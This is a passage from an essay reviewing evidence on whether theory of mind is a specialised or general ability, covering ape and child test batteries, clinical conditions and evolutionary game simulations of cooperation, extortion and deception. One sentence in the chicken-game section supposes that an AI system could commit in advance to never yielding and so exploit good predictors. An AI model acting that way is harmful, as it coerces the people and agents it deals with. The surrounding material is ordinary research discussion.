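observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Dividing the observed correlation between two tasks by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, measured these reliabilities by testing 43 great apes every two weeks for about a year and a half. Most tasks had a reliability of about 0.75, but a task in which the apes chose between five and seven pieces of food had a reliability of only 0.47. If that task had an observed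 correlation of 0.30 with one of the others, the estimated true correlation would be 0.30 / √(0.47 × 0.75), or about 0.51. If the true correlation were perfect, the observed correlation would be only about 0.59.

Unreliability does not explain every low correlation, though. Bohn and colleagues used a model that removes measurement error and found substantial correlations between several of the non-social tasks. Their one social task, which recorded whether an ape looked up when the experimenter did, mostly had correlations close to zero with the other tasks. It was reliable enough, but it may not measure social ability very well. Apes got no reward for looking up and there was nothing interesting on the ceiling, so a clever ape might have stopped looking.

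Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, asked whether free-ranging Japanese macaques with a central place in the grooming network were better at social tasks. They found that centrality was linked to performance on the transparent-cylinder test of self-control that the lemurs took, but not to performance on social or physical tasks. Unreliable testing limits what the study can show.

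But the social tasks could hardly have detected a link. In one of them, monkeys had 12 chances to use a social cue to choose between two options, and chose correctly 56% of the time. If every monkey had the same ability, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the actual figure was 0.13. On the cylinder test, luck would produce about 0.16, but the actual figure was 0.30. So the cylinder test detected real differences between monkeys, while the social task seems to have detected almost none.

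### Why a general factor does not prove a single mechanism

In a hypothetical example, six mental processes are independent of one another, and four tests each draw equally on three of them. Every pair of tests shares exactly one process, and no process contributes to more than two tests.

| | Processes used |
| --- | --- |
| Test A | 1, 2, 3 |
| Test B | 1, 4, 5 |
| Test C | 2, 4, 6 |
| Test D | 3, 5, 6 |

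Any two of the four tests share one of their three processes, so they correlate at 1/3. In a factor analysis, a single general factor would fit these correlations perfectly, with a loading of 0.58 on every test, even though no process contributes to all four.

A general factor can also come from something other than the abilities the tests are meant to measure. An attentive or hungry animal may do better on every test, and Bohn and colleagues suggest that attentiveness and motivation could explain the correlations they found. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) point out in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* that variation in some basic property of brain tissue could also make all of an individual's specialised systems work better or worse together.

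### One general mechanism or a specialised one

The argument for a general mechanism is that the same process can predict both objects and other agents. A mechanism that lets an ape infer from a rattling sound that a cup holds food could also, with enough experience of rivals, let it infer from a rival's behaviour that the rival is hungry.

Supporters of specialised mechanisms reply that minds are unusually hard to learn about, because nobody can check a guess about a belief by observing it, and people hide or fake their intentions. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* adds that theory of mind develops on a similar schedule across cultures and can vary independently of other abilities, as we would expect of a specialised adaptation.

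The best-known proposal of this kind is Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's cheater detection mechanism. Their evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards showing A, T, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other". The answer is A and 7, since only these could reveal an A without a 4. About 10% of people get it right.

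Now suppose the rule is "if you drive my car, you have to fill up afterwards", and each card shows on one side whether someone drove the car and on the other whether they filled up. The logic is the same, but with rules of this type 65% to 80% of people choose the right cards, which here are "drove" and "didn't fill up". Cosmides and Tooby argue that people automatically look for anyone who took a benefit without meeting its condition. In 1989 Cosmides reversed such rules, as in "if you fill up, you may drive my car", so that looking for cheaters no longer gave the logically correct answer. Most people still chose the cards that would expose a cheater.

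If the mechanism is separate from general reasoning, good reasoners should have little advantage at detecting cheaters. Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, compared students' scores on the card task with their scores on three trick questions that require resisting an obvious wrong answer. For an ordinary rule the correlation was 0.38, and for a social rule it was 0.16, which was not significantly different from zero. But with about 55 students in each group, a gap that large could easily arise by chance.

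Their third experiment is more convincing. Some of the 281 students had to keep a pattern of dots in mind while choosing cards. This made them worse at the ordinary rule but had no measurable effect on the social one, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Checking for cheaters therefore seems to take less mental effort than checking an abstract rule. That doesn't mean people evolved a mechanism for it, since years of practice can also make a skill effortless. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that earlier correlational studies, which used different scenarios, had conflicting results.

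*Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby, 2010) extended the idea to intentions. In its scenario, volunteers assign children to school districts and could cheat by placing some in better schools than their parents have paid for. Participants looked for cheaters more carefully when the volunteers could benefit their own children. They looked less carefully when code numbers hid the children's identities, which made cheating impossible, and when rule-breaking was accidental. Each change shifted performance by about 20 percentage points.

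Cheater detection therefore depends on inferring other people's motives, opportunities and intentions. But someone using only general reasoning would consider the same three things, so these results don't show whether people detect cheaters with a specialized mechanism or with general reasoning.

New Caledonian crows may be a better case for specialisation. They are skilled with tools and seem to reason about causes. But according to *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, they solved a joint task without understanding that a partner could act as a "social tool".

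### Test batteries in animals

Banerjee and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. The general factor loaded most heavily (0.54) on a task in which food was placed behind one barrier five times in a row and then behind another. The one social task had the second-lowest loading, 0.25, so the factor explained only about 6% of its variation. On average, the factor explained about 13% of the variation across all the tasks, compared with around 40% in typical human test batteries.

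The social task recorded how long a tamarin spent watching another through peepholes. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that it measures cognition, since there is no correct amount of time to watch. Every loading was positive, but their model calculates each one as the square root of a share of variation, so none could have been negative. A more informative check was whether the general factor could predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task. It did so 64.5% of the time, and random data beat that in only about 2% of simulations. This is fairly good evidence for a weak general factor, but very little evidence about social ability.

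In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) gave wild Australian magpies three physical tasks and one social task. The physical tasks tested memory, colour learning and whether a bird would choose the larger of two amounts of cheese. In the social task, a magpie watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then searched for it. The table shows the loadings for the 36 birds that completed all four tasks.

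| Task | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning which colour hides food | 0.785 | 0.096 |
| Remembering where food is | 0.747 | −0.087 |
| Choosing the larger amount | 0.629 | −0.432 |
| Watching where a person hides food | 0.290 | 0.902 |

The first component captured 41% of the variation, about as much as g does in people, but the minimum possible with four tasks is 25%. None of the six correlations between pairs of tasks was statistically significant, and the average loading of 0.61 was just above the top of the range from shuffled data (0.58).

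The social task stands apart from the others, which Blackburn and colleagues take as tentative support for two separate abilities. But with only one social task, they can't tell whether it stands apart because it is social. A magpie could also find the cheese by remembering where it last saw some, without any idea of what the person wanted or knew. In an earlier battery of only physical tasks, one component captured 65% of the variation in the same species, so leaving out social tasks can make intelligence look more general than it is.

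Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, tested for specialisation differently, by combining results from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks. The tasks covered self-control, memory, tracking food under moving cups, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach. Differences in how well species did overall accounted for 17% of the variation. Another 17% came from species being unusually good or bad at one kind of task. For example, spider monkeys excelled at the cloth and string tasks, and orangutans at self-control.

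So primate minds seem to be partly general and partly specialised. But because none of the 17 tasks was social, the study found specialisation only within non-social ability and did not test whether social ability is separate. Stable differences between individuals of the same species explained less than 4% of the variation.

The best recent evidence on individual apes comes from *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), in which Bohn and colleagues tested 48 apes of four species in ten sessions over a year and a half. Non-social tasks correlated well with one another. Social tasks did not correlate with the non-social ones or with each other. These results are evidence against both a single mechanism behind all of an ape's abilities and a single social ability. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently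 From Each Other*, Bohn thinks researchers still lack tests designed to measure the different parts of ape cognition.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people are simply more intelligent than other apes, young children should outperform other apes about equally on social and physical problems. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

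| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the three physical scales. Children averaged 74% on the three social scales, while chimpanzees averaged 36%. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved specialised social skills, which let children learn what their group knows and so develop other abilities later.

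Both halves of this result depend heavily on one or two tasks. More than half of the social gap comes from social learning, in which the child or ape had to copy a demonstrated solution. Without it, the social averages would be about 69% for children and 49% for chimpanzees. The tie on causality depends on a single trial in which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children successfully used a stick to reach a reward. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. In one of these, they had to find hidden food by the noise it made, and in another by a change in the shape of whatever covered it.

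Herrmann and colleagues notice this pattern and suggest that a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's mental states, may be what distinguishes people. They still consider it plausible that this ability evolved for understanding minds and later spread to physical causes, but their data can't show which came first.

Upbringing also complicates the comparison, because people ran the tests and the children had grown up among people and had been talking for about a year. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that a human partner put apes at a disadvantage, and that bolder apes did no better on the social tests. Nervousness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the children may still have had far more practice at copying people and following their pointing.

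In 2010, Herrmann and four colleagues looked again at the children and chimpanzees to see which task scores were correlated within each species. In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities*, they report a spatial factor in both species. Children also had one factor for other physical tasks and another for social tasks. According to Amici and colleagues, chimpanzees had only one further factor, which combined two physical tasks with two social ones.

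This suggests that social ability became more separate from non-social ability during human evolution. The chimpanzee result is less reliable, because so few chimpanzees succeeded at social learning that their scores could hardly correlate with anything. It also fits poorly with the 2026 study, in which apes' social and non-social scores were unrelated.

### Theory of mind and intelligence tests in people

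Psychologists have argued for a century about whether social and non-social abilities rise together in people. Edward Thorndike coined the term "social intelligence" for the ability to understand and manage other people. David Wechsler, who designed the most widely used IQ tests, thought it was "just general intelligence applied to social situations", as *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability* recounts.

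In a 2014 meta-analysis, Baker, Peterson and colleagues combined 77 correlations, from 3,583 people, between scores on intelligence tests and Reading the Mind in the Eyes. In the Eyes test, people see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The average correlation was 0.24 and was about the same for verbal and non-verbal intelligence. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to do a little better on the Eyes test, but intelligence accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Eyes test scores.

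Measurement error makes the observed correlation between the eyes test and intelligence tests weaker than the true one. If the eyes test had a reliability of 0.6 and the intelligence tests 0.9, the estimated true correlation would be about 0.33, which is still far from 1. But some of the correlation may come from vocabulary, because the eyes test uses difficult words such as "despondent". Many researchers also think the eyes test measures recognition of emotions more than reasoning about beliefs.

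The link is stronger for false-belief tasks in young children. Milligan, Astington and Dack (2007) combined 104 studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between performance on these tasks and language ability. But language is only one part of intelligence. Both abilities also improve quickly at this age, so older children in a sample tend to score higher on both. Overall, people who reason well are somewhat better than average at judging what others think and feel, but there are many exceptions in both directions.

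### Autism, Williams syndrome and psychopathy

Some researchers argue that theory of mind has a specialised mechanism because some conditions seem to damage one ability and spare another. This is weak evidence if the same ability is always the one damaged, because that ability may be the harder one. Finding one group with good reasoning and poor theory of mind, and another with the reverse, would be much stronger evidence.

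Autistic children with higher verbal ability are more likely to pass false-belief tasks, although autism is the usual example of good reasoning with poor theory of mind, largely because of the 1985 Sally-Anne study. Francesca Happé reported in 1995 that typically developing children had an even chance of passing these tasks at a verbal mental age of about four, and autistic children at about nine. So language or reasoning seems to help autistic children pass, even if they need more of it.

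In a 2019 review, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued that the original finding often fails to replicate, that different theory-of-mind tests correlate poorly with one another, and that other groups also fail them. For example, deaf children with hearing parents often pass late if they learn to sign late. This is probably because they miss out on early conversation about what people think, rather than because they lack a mental mechanism, and something similar could be true of some autistic children. Damian Milton has pointed out that non-autistic people also often misread autistic people. Autism is therefore decent evidence that theory of mind can lag behind other abilities, but poor evidence that the lag comes from a missing inborn mechanism.

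Williams syndrome was thought to be the reverse case. This rare genetic condition usually causes intellectual disability, with especially poor spatial skills, but people with it tend to be talkative, interested in faces and very friendly. In 1995 Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found that most of the people with Williams syndrome they tested passed false-belief tasks. But many were teenagers or adults, and most typically developing children pass such tasks by about age five.

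In a fairer comparison in 2000, Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan matched children with Williams syndrome to children with other intellectual disabilities, and the children with Williams syndrome did no better on false-belief tasks. Earlier researchers had apparently mistaken these children's sociability for social understanding. The case for a full double dissociation is much weaker without Williams syndrome, although these children do show that someone can be strongly interested in people without being very good at working out what they believe.

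Psychopathic people show little guilt or concern for others, and many manipulate people. In 1996 James Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners did as well as other prisoners on stories that required inferring what characters thought. This suggests that psychopathy reduces the disposition to cooperate but leaves reasoning and theory of mind largely intact. Because it spares both abilities, it can't show that they are separate from each other.

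People with psychopathic traits may not understand others in an entirely normal way. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) had prisoners count dots in a picture while a cartoon figure in it could see only some of them. Most people are slower when the figure sees a different number, apparently because they take in its view without meaning to. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits showed less of this slowing, but they could report what the figure saw when asked. So they may be able to take another person's perspective but do so less often by default. Critics of the task think the figure merely draws attention to one side, as an arrow would. If so, the result may have little to do with theory of mind.

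## When does selection favour agents that model other minds?

Test scores show which abilities go together in living apes and children, but not why theory of mind would spread. Researchers study that question with evolutionary simulations, in which invented agents play games with one another and the successful kinds multiply. These simulations show whether a proposed explanation could work and under what conditions, but they aren't evidence of what happened to our ancestors.

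### How an evolutionary simulation works

The researcher chooses the strategies that will compete, such as always cooperating, always defecting, or copying the partner's last move. Agents with these strategies then play a game in pairs, and each agent's payoff is the total of its points.

In a Moran process, the number of agents stays fixed. At each step, the computer picks one agent at random to change its strategy and another for it to copy. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be picked for copying. Suppose nine of ten agents have earned 2 points each and the tenth has earned 4. If the odds are proportional to payoff, the computer picks the tenth to be copied with probability 4/22, or 18%, compared with 10% if payoffs made no difference. Occasionally, the agent changing its strategy adopts a random one instead, to represent mutation.

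Luck matters a lot in a group of ten, where a new strategy used by a single agent has a one in ten chance of taking over even if it earns exactly as much as the others. Researchers therefore calculate each type's average share of the population over an endless run. A share of 70% may mean that the population is usually all of one type and sometimes all of another, rather than a stable mixture. Some studies instead use replicator dynamics, which treat the population as infinitely large, so luck plays no part and a type's share grows whenever it earns more than the average.

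With either method, the result depends on which strategies the researcher enters. A strategy may win only because nobody entered the one that would beat it.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that tries to infer what its partner cares about and helps those who would help it. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. In a two-player game, it picks the action with the highest value of

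own payoff + (belief that the partner is also a Reciprocator) × (partner's payoff)

where the belief is a probability between 0 and 1. Its main competitors are a selfish agent, which counts only its own payoff, and an altruistic agent, which counts everyone's payoff equally.

In one simple game, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, while keeping leaves both at 0. A Reciprocator values giving at −1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to its partner also being a Reciprocator. This value is positive, and the agent gives, when *p* exceeds 1/3.

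The agent updates its belief about its partner's type by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each type by the chance that this type would have acted as the partner did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator, each agent has a 10% chance of taking the wrong action by accident, and Alice moves first and keeps.

| Alice's possible type | Bob's prior | Chance that this type keeps | Product | Bob's new belief |
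| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.17 |
| Altruistic | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

Bob's belief that Alice is a Reciprocator drops to about 0.17, which is below 1/3, so he keeps too.

Now suppose Alice is a Reciprocator who kept by accident, and Bob then keeps too. To interpret his move, she has to consider what he believes about her. After watching her keep, a Reciprocator or a selfish agent would keep 90% of the time, but an altruist would do so only 10% of the time. Her belief that Bob is a Reciprocator therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.64. She gives on her next turn, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator returns to 0.5, and barring more accidents the two cooperate from then on. If each had copied the other's last move, both would have kept on every turn until the next accident.

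Here agents use theory of mind to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. In principle Alice would also need to know what Bob thinks she thinks, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each agent work out what an outsider would conclude from everything that both players saw.

Ten agents then evolved in a stream of games with randomly drawn costs, benefits and options, so no agent could rely on a move labelled "cooperate". The table shows which type had the largest long-run share.

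| What varied | Selfish agents lead | Reciprocators lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games per pair, with 2.5% accidents | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |
| Rate of accidents, with nine games per pair | 30% or more | below 30% |
| Rate of misperceived actions, with pairs that meet once in public | 7.5% or more | below 7.5% |

In very short relationships, a Reciprocator is generous to a selfish partner and has little time to benefit from learning that the partner is selfish. Accidents make each action less informative, so agents need longer relationships to identify one another. Misperception does more damage because agents who saw different things form different beliefs, while each assumes the others saw what it saw.

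Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also entered the Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against well-known fixed rules. Without the Reciprocator, cooperation broke down once the accident rate exceeded about 10%, but with it cooperation survived at two to three times that rate. The Reciprocator also did well both when players moved at the same time and when they took turns, whereas the best fixed rule differed between the two. So simple rules can sustain cooperation without any modelling when conditions are steady, and modelling becomes worthwhile when conditions are noisy or varied.

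This is good evidence that theory of mind can help cooperators survive selection. But it doesn't show that modelling other minds produces cooperation, because the researchers wrote concern for others into the agent. Without the second term in the formula, Bob would still infer Alice's type correctly, but he would keep every time. Selection only changed how common the agent was, and the agent already had both the concern and the ability to direct it towards the right partners.

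The list of competitors also left out an obvious one, a selfish agent with equally good inference. Such an agent could act like a Reciprocator until the last game and then stop cooperating. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but that holds only for an agent that has to keep up the act forever. A cheat can drop it as soon as cheating is to its advantage. The Reciprocators also faced no penalty for their extra computation, whereas brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

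### Networks that grow under selection

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), McNally, Brown and Jackson instead gave their agents no theory of mind and let selection add whatever machinery improved fitness. Each agent was a small neural network, a set of connected units that turned the results of earlier rounds into a decision to cooperate or defect. Mutations could change the connections or the number of units. The networks played either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a repeated snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would prefer the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

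Selection began to favour larger networks as populations became more cooperative. In a population where everyone defects, a tiny network that always defects does as well as any other. Once some partners reward cooperation and others exploit it, an agent benefits from remembering what happened and responding to it. Clever strategies also led selection to favour cleverer ones, an arms race that the Machiavellian version of the social intelligence hypothesis predicts.

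But the researchers measured a network's intelligence by counting its internal units. More units allow more complicated behaviour, which isn't the same as solving varied problems, and the networks faced only the social dilemmas. An extra unit might also just store more of the past without representing anything about the opponent. The study therefore supports the claim that cooperation can select for networks with more internal units, but leaves open whether those units would help with finding food or would count as theory of mind.

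### Competing and coordinating

Other researchers build agents with different depths of theory of mind and let them compete. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, defined five levels. A level-0 agent learns how often its opponent makes each choice. A level-1 agent assumes that it faces a level-0 agent and works out what that agent has learned. A level-2 agent has to discover whether its opponent is at level 0 or level 1, and so on up to level 4, with every agent assuming that its opponent is at a lower level.

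The agents played two games, each for hundreds of rounds. Hide and seek is pure competition, because the seeker wins if both choose the same place and the hider wins if they don't. In "battle of the sexes", both players do best by choosing the same option, but they prefer different options.

In hide and seek, deeper agents beat shallower ones. Level 0 died out first, then level 1, and eventually only level 4 remained. But depth had diminishing returns, because an agent's winnings shrank as the gap between it and its opponent grew. Battle of the sexes produced a stable mixture of levels 1 and 2, and agents gained nothing by reasoning more deeply. An agent that wants to coordinate has no reason to outwit its partner, so a shallow agent can predict a deep one quite well. Level-1 agents did best with deeper partners, but two level-1 agents mispredicted each other and failed to coordinate.

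Level 0 agents did not survive in either game, so both competition and coordination favoured some modelling of other minds. This held with no penalty for thinking, and it still held when Devaine and colleagues added agents that learn only from rewards. In very short games, though, these simpler learners survived alongside the agents that model others.

The same agents defect in a prisoner's dilemma at every level, because they choose each move for its immediate expected payoff. Devaine and colleagues conclude that theory of mind alone cannot explain altruism. An agent that modelled others and looked further ahead might still cooperate in a repeated game, but for its own benefit.

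### The centipede game

In hide and seek, selection kept favouring more depth. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, found a limit in the centipede game, which mixes cooperation with competition. Two players take turns to either take 80% of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. In the four-step version, the pot starts at 0.50 and player 1 moves first.

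| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At step 4, player 2 does better by taking (3.20) than by passing (1.60). Player 1 should therefore take at step 3, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Two perfect reasoners who care only about money would therefore stop at the first step and share 0.50. In experiments, most games end between a third and two thirds of the way through, and in many cases both players get more than they would have by stopping at the start.

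Each agent in the simulation inherits two numbers, a belief about the game step at which others take and a number of reasoning steps. An agent with no reasoning steps takes at the game step given by its belief. An agent with one reasoning step assumes that others have none, and tries to take one game step before them. An agent with two assumes that others have one, and again tries to take one game step before them. For example, an agent with a belief of 3 and two reasoning steps expects its opponent to take at game step 2, so it takes at game step 1. At each stage of reasoning, the agent may also miss by one game step in either direction.

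When Lenaerts and colleagues allowed no reasoning, strong selection led to agents that took immediately. When they allowed up to four reasoning steps, agents that used two became the most common and those that used four were among the rarest, although the model did not penalise reasoning. Agents also evolved a kind of optimism, expecting others to wait longer than they really did. Under strong selection, agents with three reasoning steps and the most optimistic belief could resist every other type. These agents typically took about halfway through the game.

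One reason for the limit is that an agent that misjudges what its opponent will do carries that error into every later stage of its reasoning. Another is that deep and accurate reasoning leads an agent to take at step 1, when there is very little to take.

In this game, selection favoured modelling other minds only when the pot grew, giving the agents the prospect of larger joint gains. When the pot stayed the same size and only its division changed, agents that took early and had no theory of mind dominated. So interaction with another thinking agent isn't enough to favour modelling.

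The depth of reasoning that evolves also depends on details of the model. Lenaerts and colleagues tried three ways of reasoning. Selection favoured two or three steps under one of them, and none or one under the other two. They concentrated on the first because it best matched how people play, and set the error rate (19%) for the same reason, so the resemblance between the evolved agents and people is weaker support than it looks.

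In a follow-up, *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) let different styles of reasoning compete. Some agents made random errors, some erred towards expecting the game to last longer, and others towards expecting it to end sooner. The competition also included agents that always took at once, and non-reasoners that held out for their own largest payoff.

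With a 19% error rate and strong selection, the whole population became optimists who used a single reasoning step. With a 6% error rate, optimists made up more than 60% of the population, and the most common reasoning depth was two steps. Agents that always took immediately never invaded. Under weaker selection, a mixture of about 60% one-step optimists and 40% non-reasoners was stable.

So selection in this game favours a shallow model of other minds that overestimates the other player's patience over the most accurate model, because two players who both make this error reach a bigger pot. Lenaerts and colleagues describe a related point from earlier work by Stahl. An agent that does the right thing by habit earns exactly as much as one that worked it out, so selection favours neither.

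### When a good predictor loses

Modelling can even help an agent's rivals. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, they crash and get 0. (The snowdrift game ranks its payoffs in the same order.)

Suppose that some drivers predict perfectly what the other will do, while the rest always drive straight. A predictor who meets a straight driver foresees the crash and swerves, since 1 is better than 0. The straight driver collects 4 without predicting anything. Suppose also that two predictors swerve for each other and earn 3 each. If a share p of the population always drives straight, the average payoffs are:

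- Predictors: 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p
- Straight drivers: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

The two types earn the same when p = 1/2. Straight drivers earn more and spread when p is lower, but crash into one another too often and decline when it is higher. The population therefore settles at half of each type, with both averaging 2 points. A population of only predictors would average 3.

Assuming that predictors earn 3 when they meet each other favours them, because a driver who foresees that the other will swerve gains by going straight. If one predictor in each pair, chosen at random, swerves and the other goes straight, predictors average 2.5 when they meet, and straight drivers settle at 60% of the population.

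Each predictor is right to yield, since crashing would be worse for it. But predictors lose ground because their readiness to yield rewards stubbornness. An agent that can commit in advance to not yielding, as some AI systems might, could exploit any good predictor.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a subtler version of the same trap. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) explains, a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. If giving costs 1 and yields 3, one way to do this is as follows:

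| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner gives |
| --- | --- |
| Both gave | 6/7 |
| Only the extortioner gave | 1/2 |
| Only the partner gave | 5/14 |
| Neither gave | 0 |

In a long game, this player earns twice as much as its partner. If the partner always gives, both give in 5/7 of the rounds and only the partner gives in the other 2/7. The extortioner then averages 5/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 3 = 2.29 points a round, and the partner averages 5/7 × 2 − 2/7 × 1 = 1.14. If the partner never gives, both eventually earn nothing. A partner that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its score will therefore learn to give every time, even though it gets little more than half of the 2 points a round it would get from fair cooperation.

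Press and Dyson write that only a player with a theory of mind about the opponent can do better. For that player, the contest becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A player who understands that the extortioner is also trying to score points can refuse to give until the terms improve. Refusing works only if the extortioner will notice and change. Against a program that follows the table forever, the best reply is to give in, as it is for the predictor in chicken.

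People seem to respond to this difference. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes an experiment in which people played against extortionate and generous programs for either 60 or 500 rounds. When the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and people gave in more often than when the game was short or they hadn't been told. A plausible explanation is that people resist extortion partly to teach the other player a lesson, and see no point in doing so when they know it is a computer.

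When two of these extortioners meet, however, each would have to earn twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn zero. This limits how far extortion can spread under selection. In a large population made up only of extortioners and agents that always give, extortioners would settle at one fifth of the population. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this strategy, with rounded probabilities, alongside their other fixed rules. Reciprocators outcompeted all of them in nearly every condition, presumably because an agent that refuses so often soon looks selfish.

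### Deception

When agents cooperate only with cooperators, others can benefit by appearing cooperative. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled this with conditional cooperators, open defectors, and deceivers, who defect but give up a small part of their payoff to hide it. Receiving help adds 1.5 to an agent's payoff and giving it subtracts 0.5, so cooperators each gain 1 per round with each other. Cooperators mistakenly help an open defector in 20% of interactions.

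If deceivers hide their defection 80% of the time, cooperators help them in 84% of interactions, counting ordinary mistakes, which is worth 1.26 per round. Deceivers can then invade a population of cooperators if hiding lowers their payoff by less than 0.26. If they succeed only half the time, they get help in 60% of interactions, worth 0.90, and can't invade even if hiding barely lowers their payoff.

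Successful deceivers eventually run out of cooperators to fool. Open defectors, who don't spend effort hiding their defection, then replace them, and both cooperation and deception disappear. McNally and Jackson found that deceivers could last alongside cooperators if deception became harder as it became more common, for example because cooperators learned to spot it.

They also compared 24 primate species, scoring each on whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to care for others' young. Species with more of these behaviours had more reports of deception, even after corrections for shared ancestry, neocortex ratio and how much each species had been studied. Neocortex ratio made no significant difference. The comparison is suggestive at best, because most of the reports are anecdotes, as McNally and Jackson stress, and because their score adds coalitions to shared infant care,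 which Shultz and Dunbar found in two separate clusters of primate behaviour.

Selection can favour deception without favouring theory of mind. A monkey can learn to hide its behaviour without any idea of what others can see, just as a lemur can learn to avoid faces. The case for deeper modelling is stronger when the other side is also looking for signs of deceit. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulates a society of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, so each side's advance favoured a further advance by the other.

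Training can have a similar effect on a single pair of agents. In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* (2023), a buyer's choices reveal its preferences to a seller. The researchers gave both agents the ability to reason about each other's reasoning and rewarded each only for its own gains, with no direct reward for deception. The buyer learned to make choices that revealed less about its preferences, and the seller learned to distrust those choices. Here too the theory of mind was built in, so the experiment shows how selfish agents use it but not whether they would develop it.

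The mixture of cooperation and conflict seems to affect how strongly selection favours modelling other minds. In a simulation in *The Evolution of Political Intelligence* (Orbell, Morikawa and Allen, 2002), agents chose between playing a prisoner's dilemma and hawk–dove, a contest with the same ranking of payoffs as chicken, based on what they could find out about each other. Abilities to manipulate that information and to see through manipulation evolved furthest when the cooperative game was usually more attractive but conflict was sometimes worthwhile too. In Devaine and colleagues' study, by contrast, pure competition favoured the agents that modelled others most deeply. One possible reason is that Devaine's hide-and-seek players had to play whoever they met, whereas Orbell's agents could use what they learned to decide which game to play.

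## Is cooperation a selected trait or a by-product?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built concern for others into their Bayesian Reciprocator, so their simulation can't show where such concern would come from. Concern for others may have spread because helping benefited the helpers or their relatives. Alternatively, helpful acts may be a by-product of, for example, a general ability to learn which actions are rewarded. Cooperation should appear in any intelligent agent if it is a by-product of intelligence, but if selection has to favour it specifically, an agent that became intelligent for other reasons may not cooperate at all.

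### Defining cooperation by outcome or by selection

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) counts a behaviour as cooperation only if it benefits another individual and selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. West and colleagues think the simplest definition, which counts any behaviour that benefits someone else, is too broad. It would mean that an elephant cooperates with the beetles that feed on its dung.

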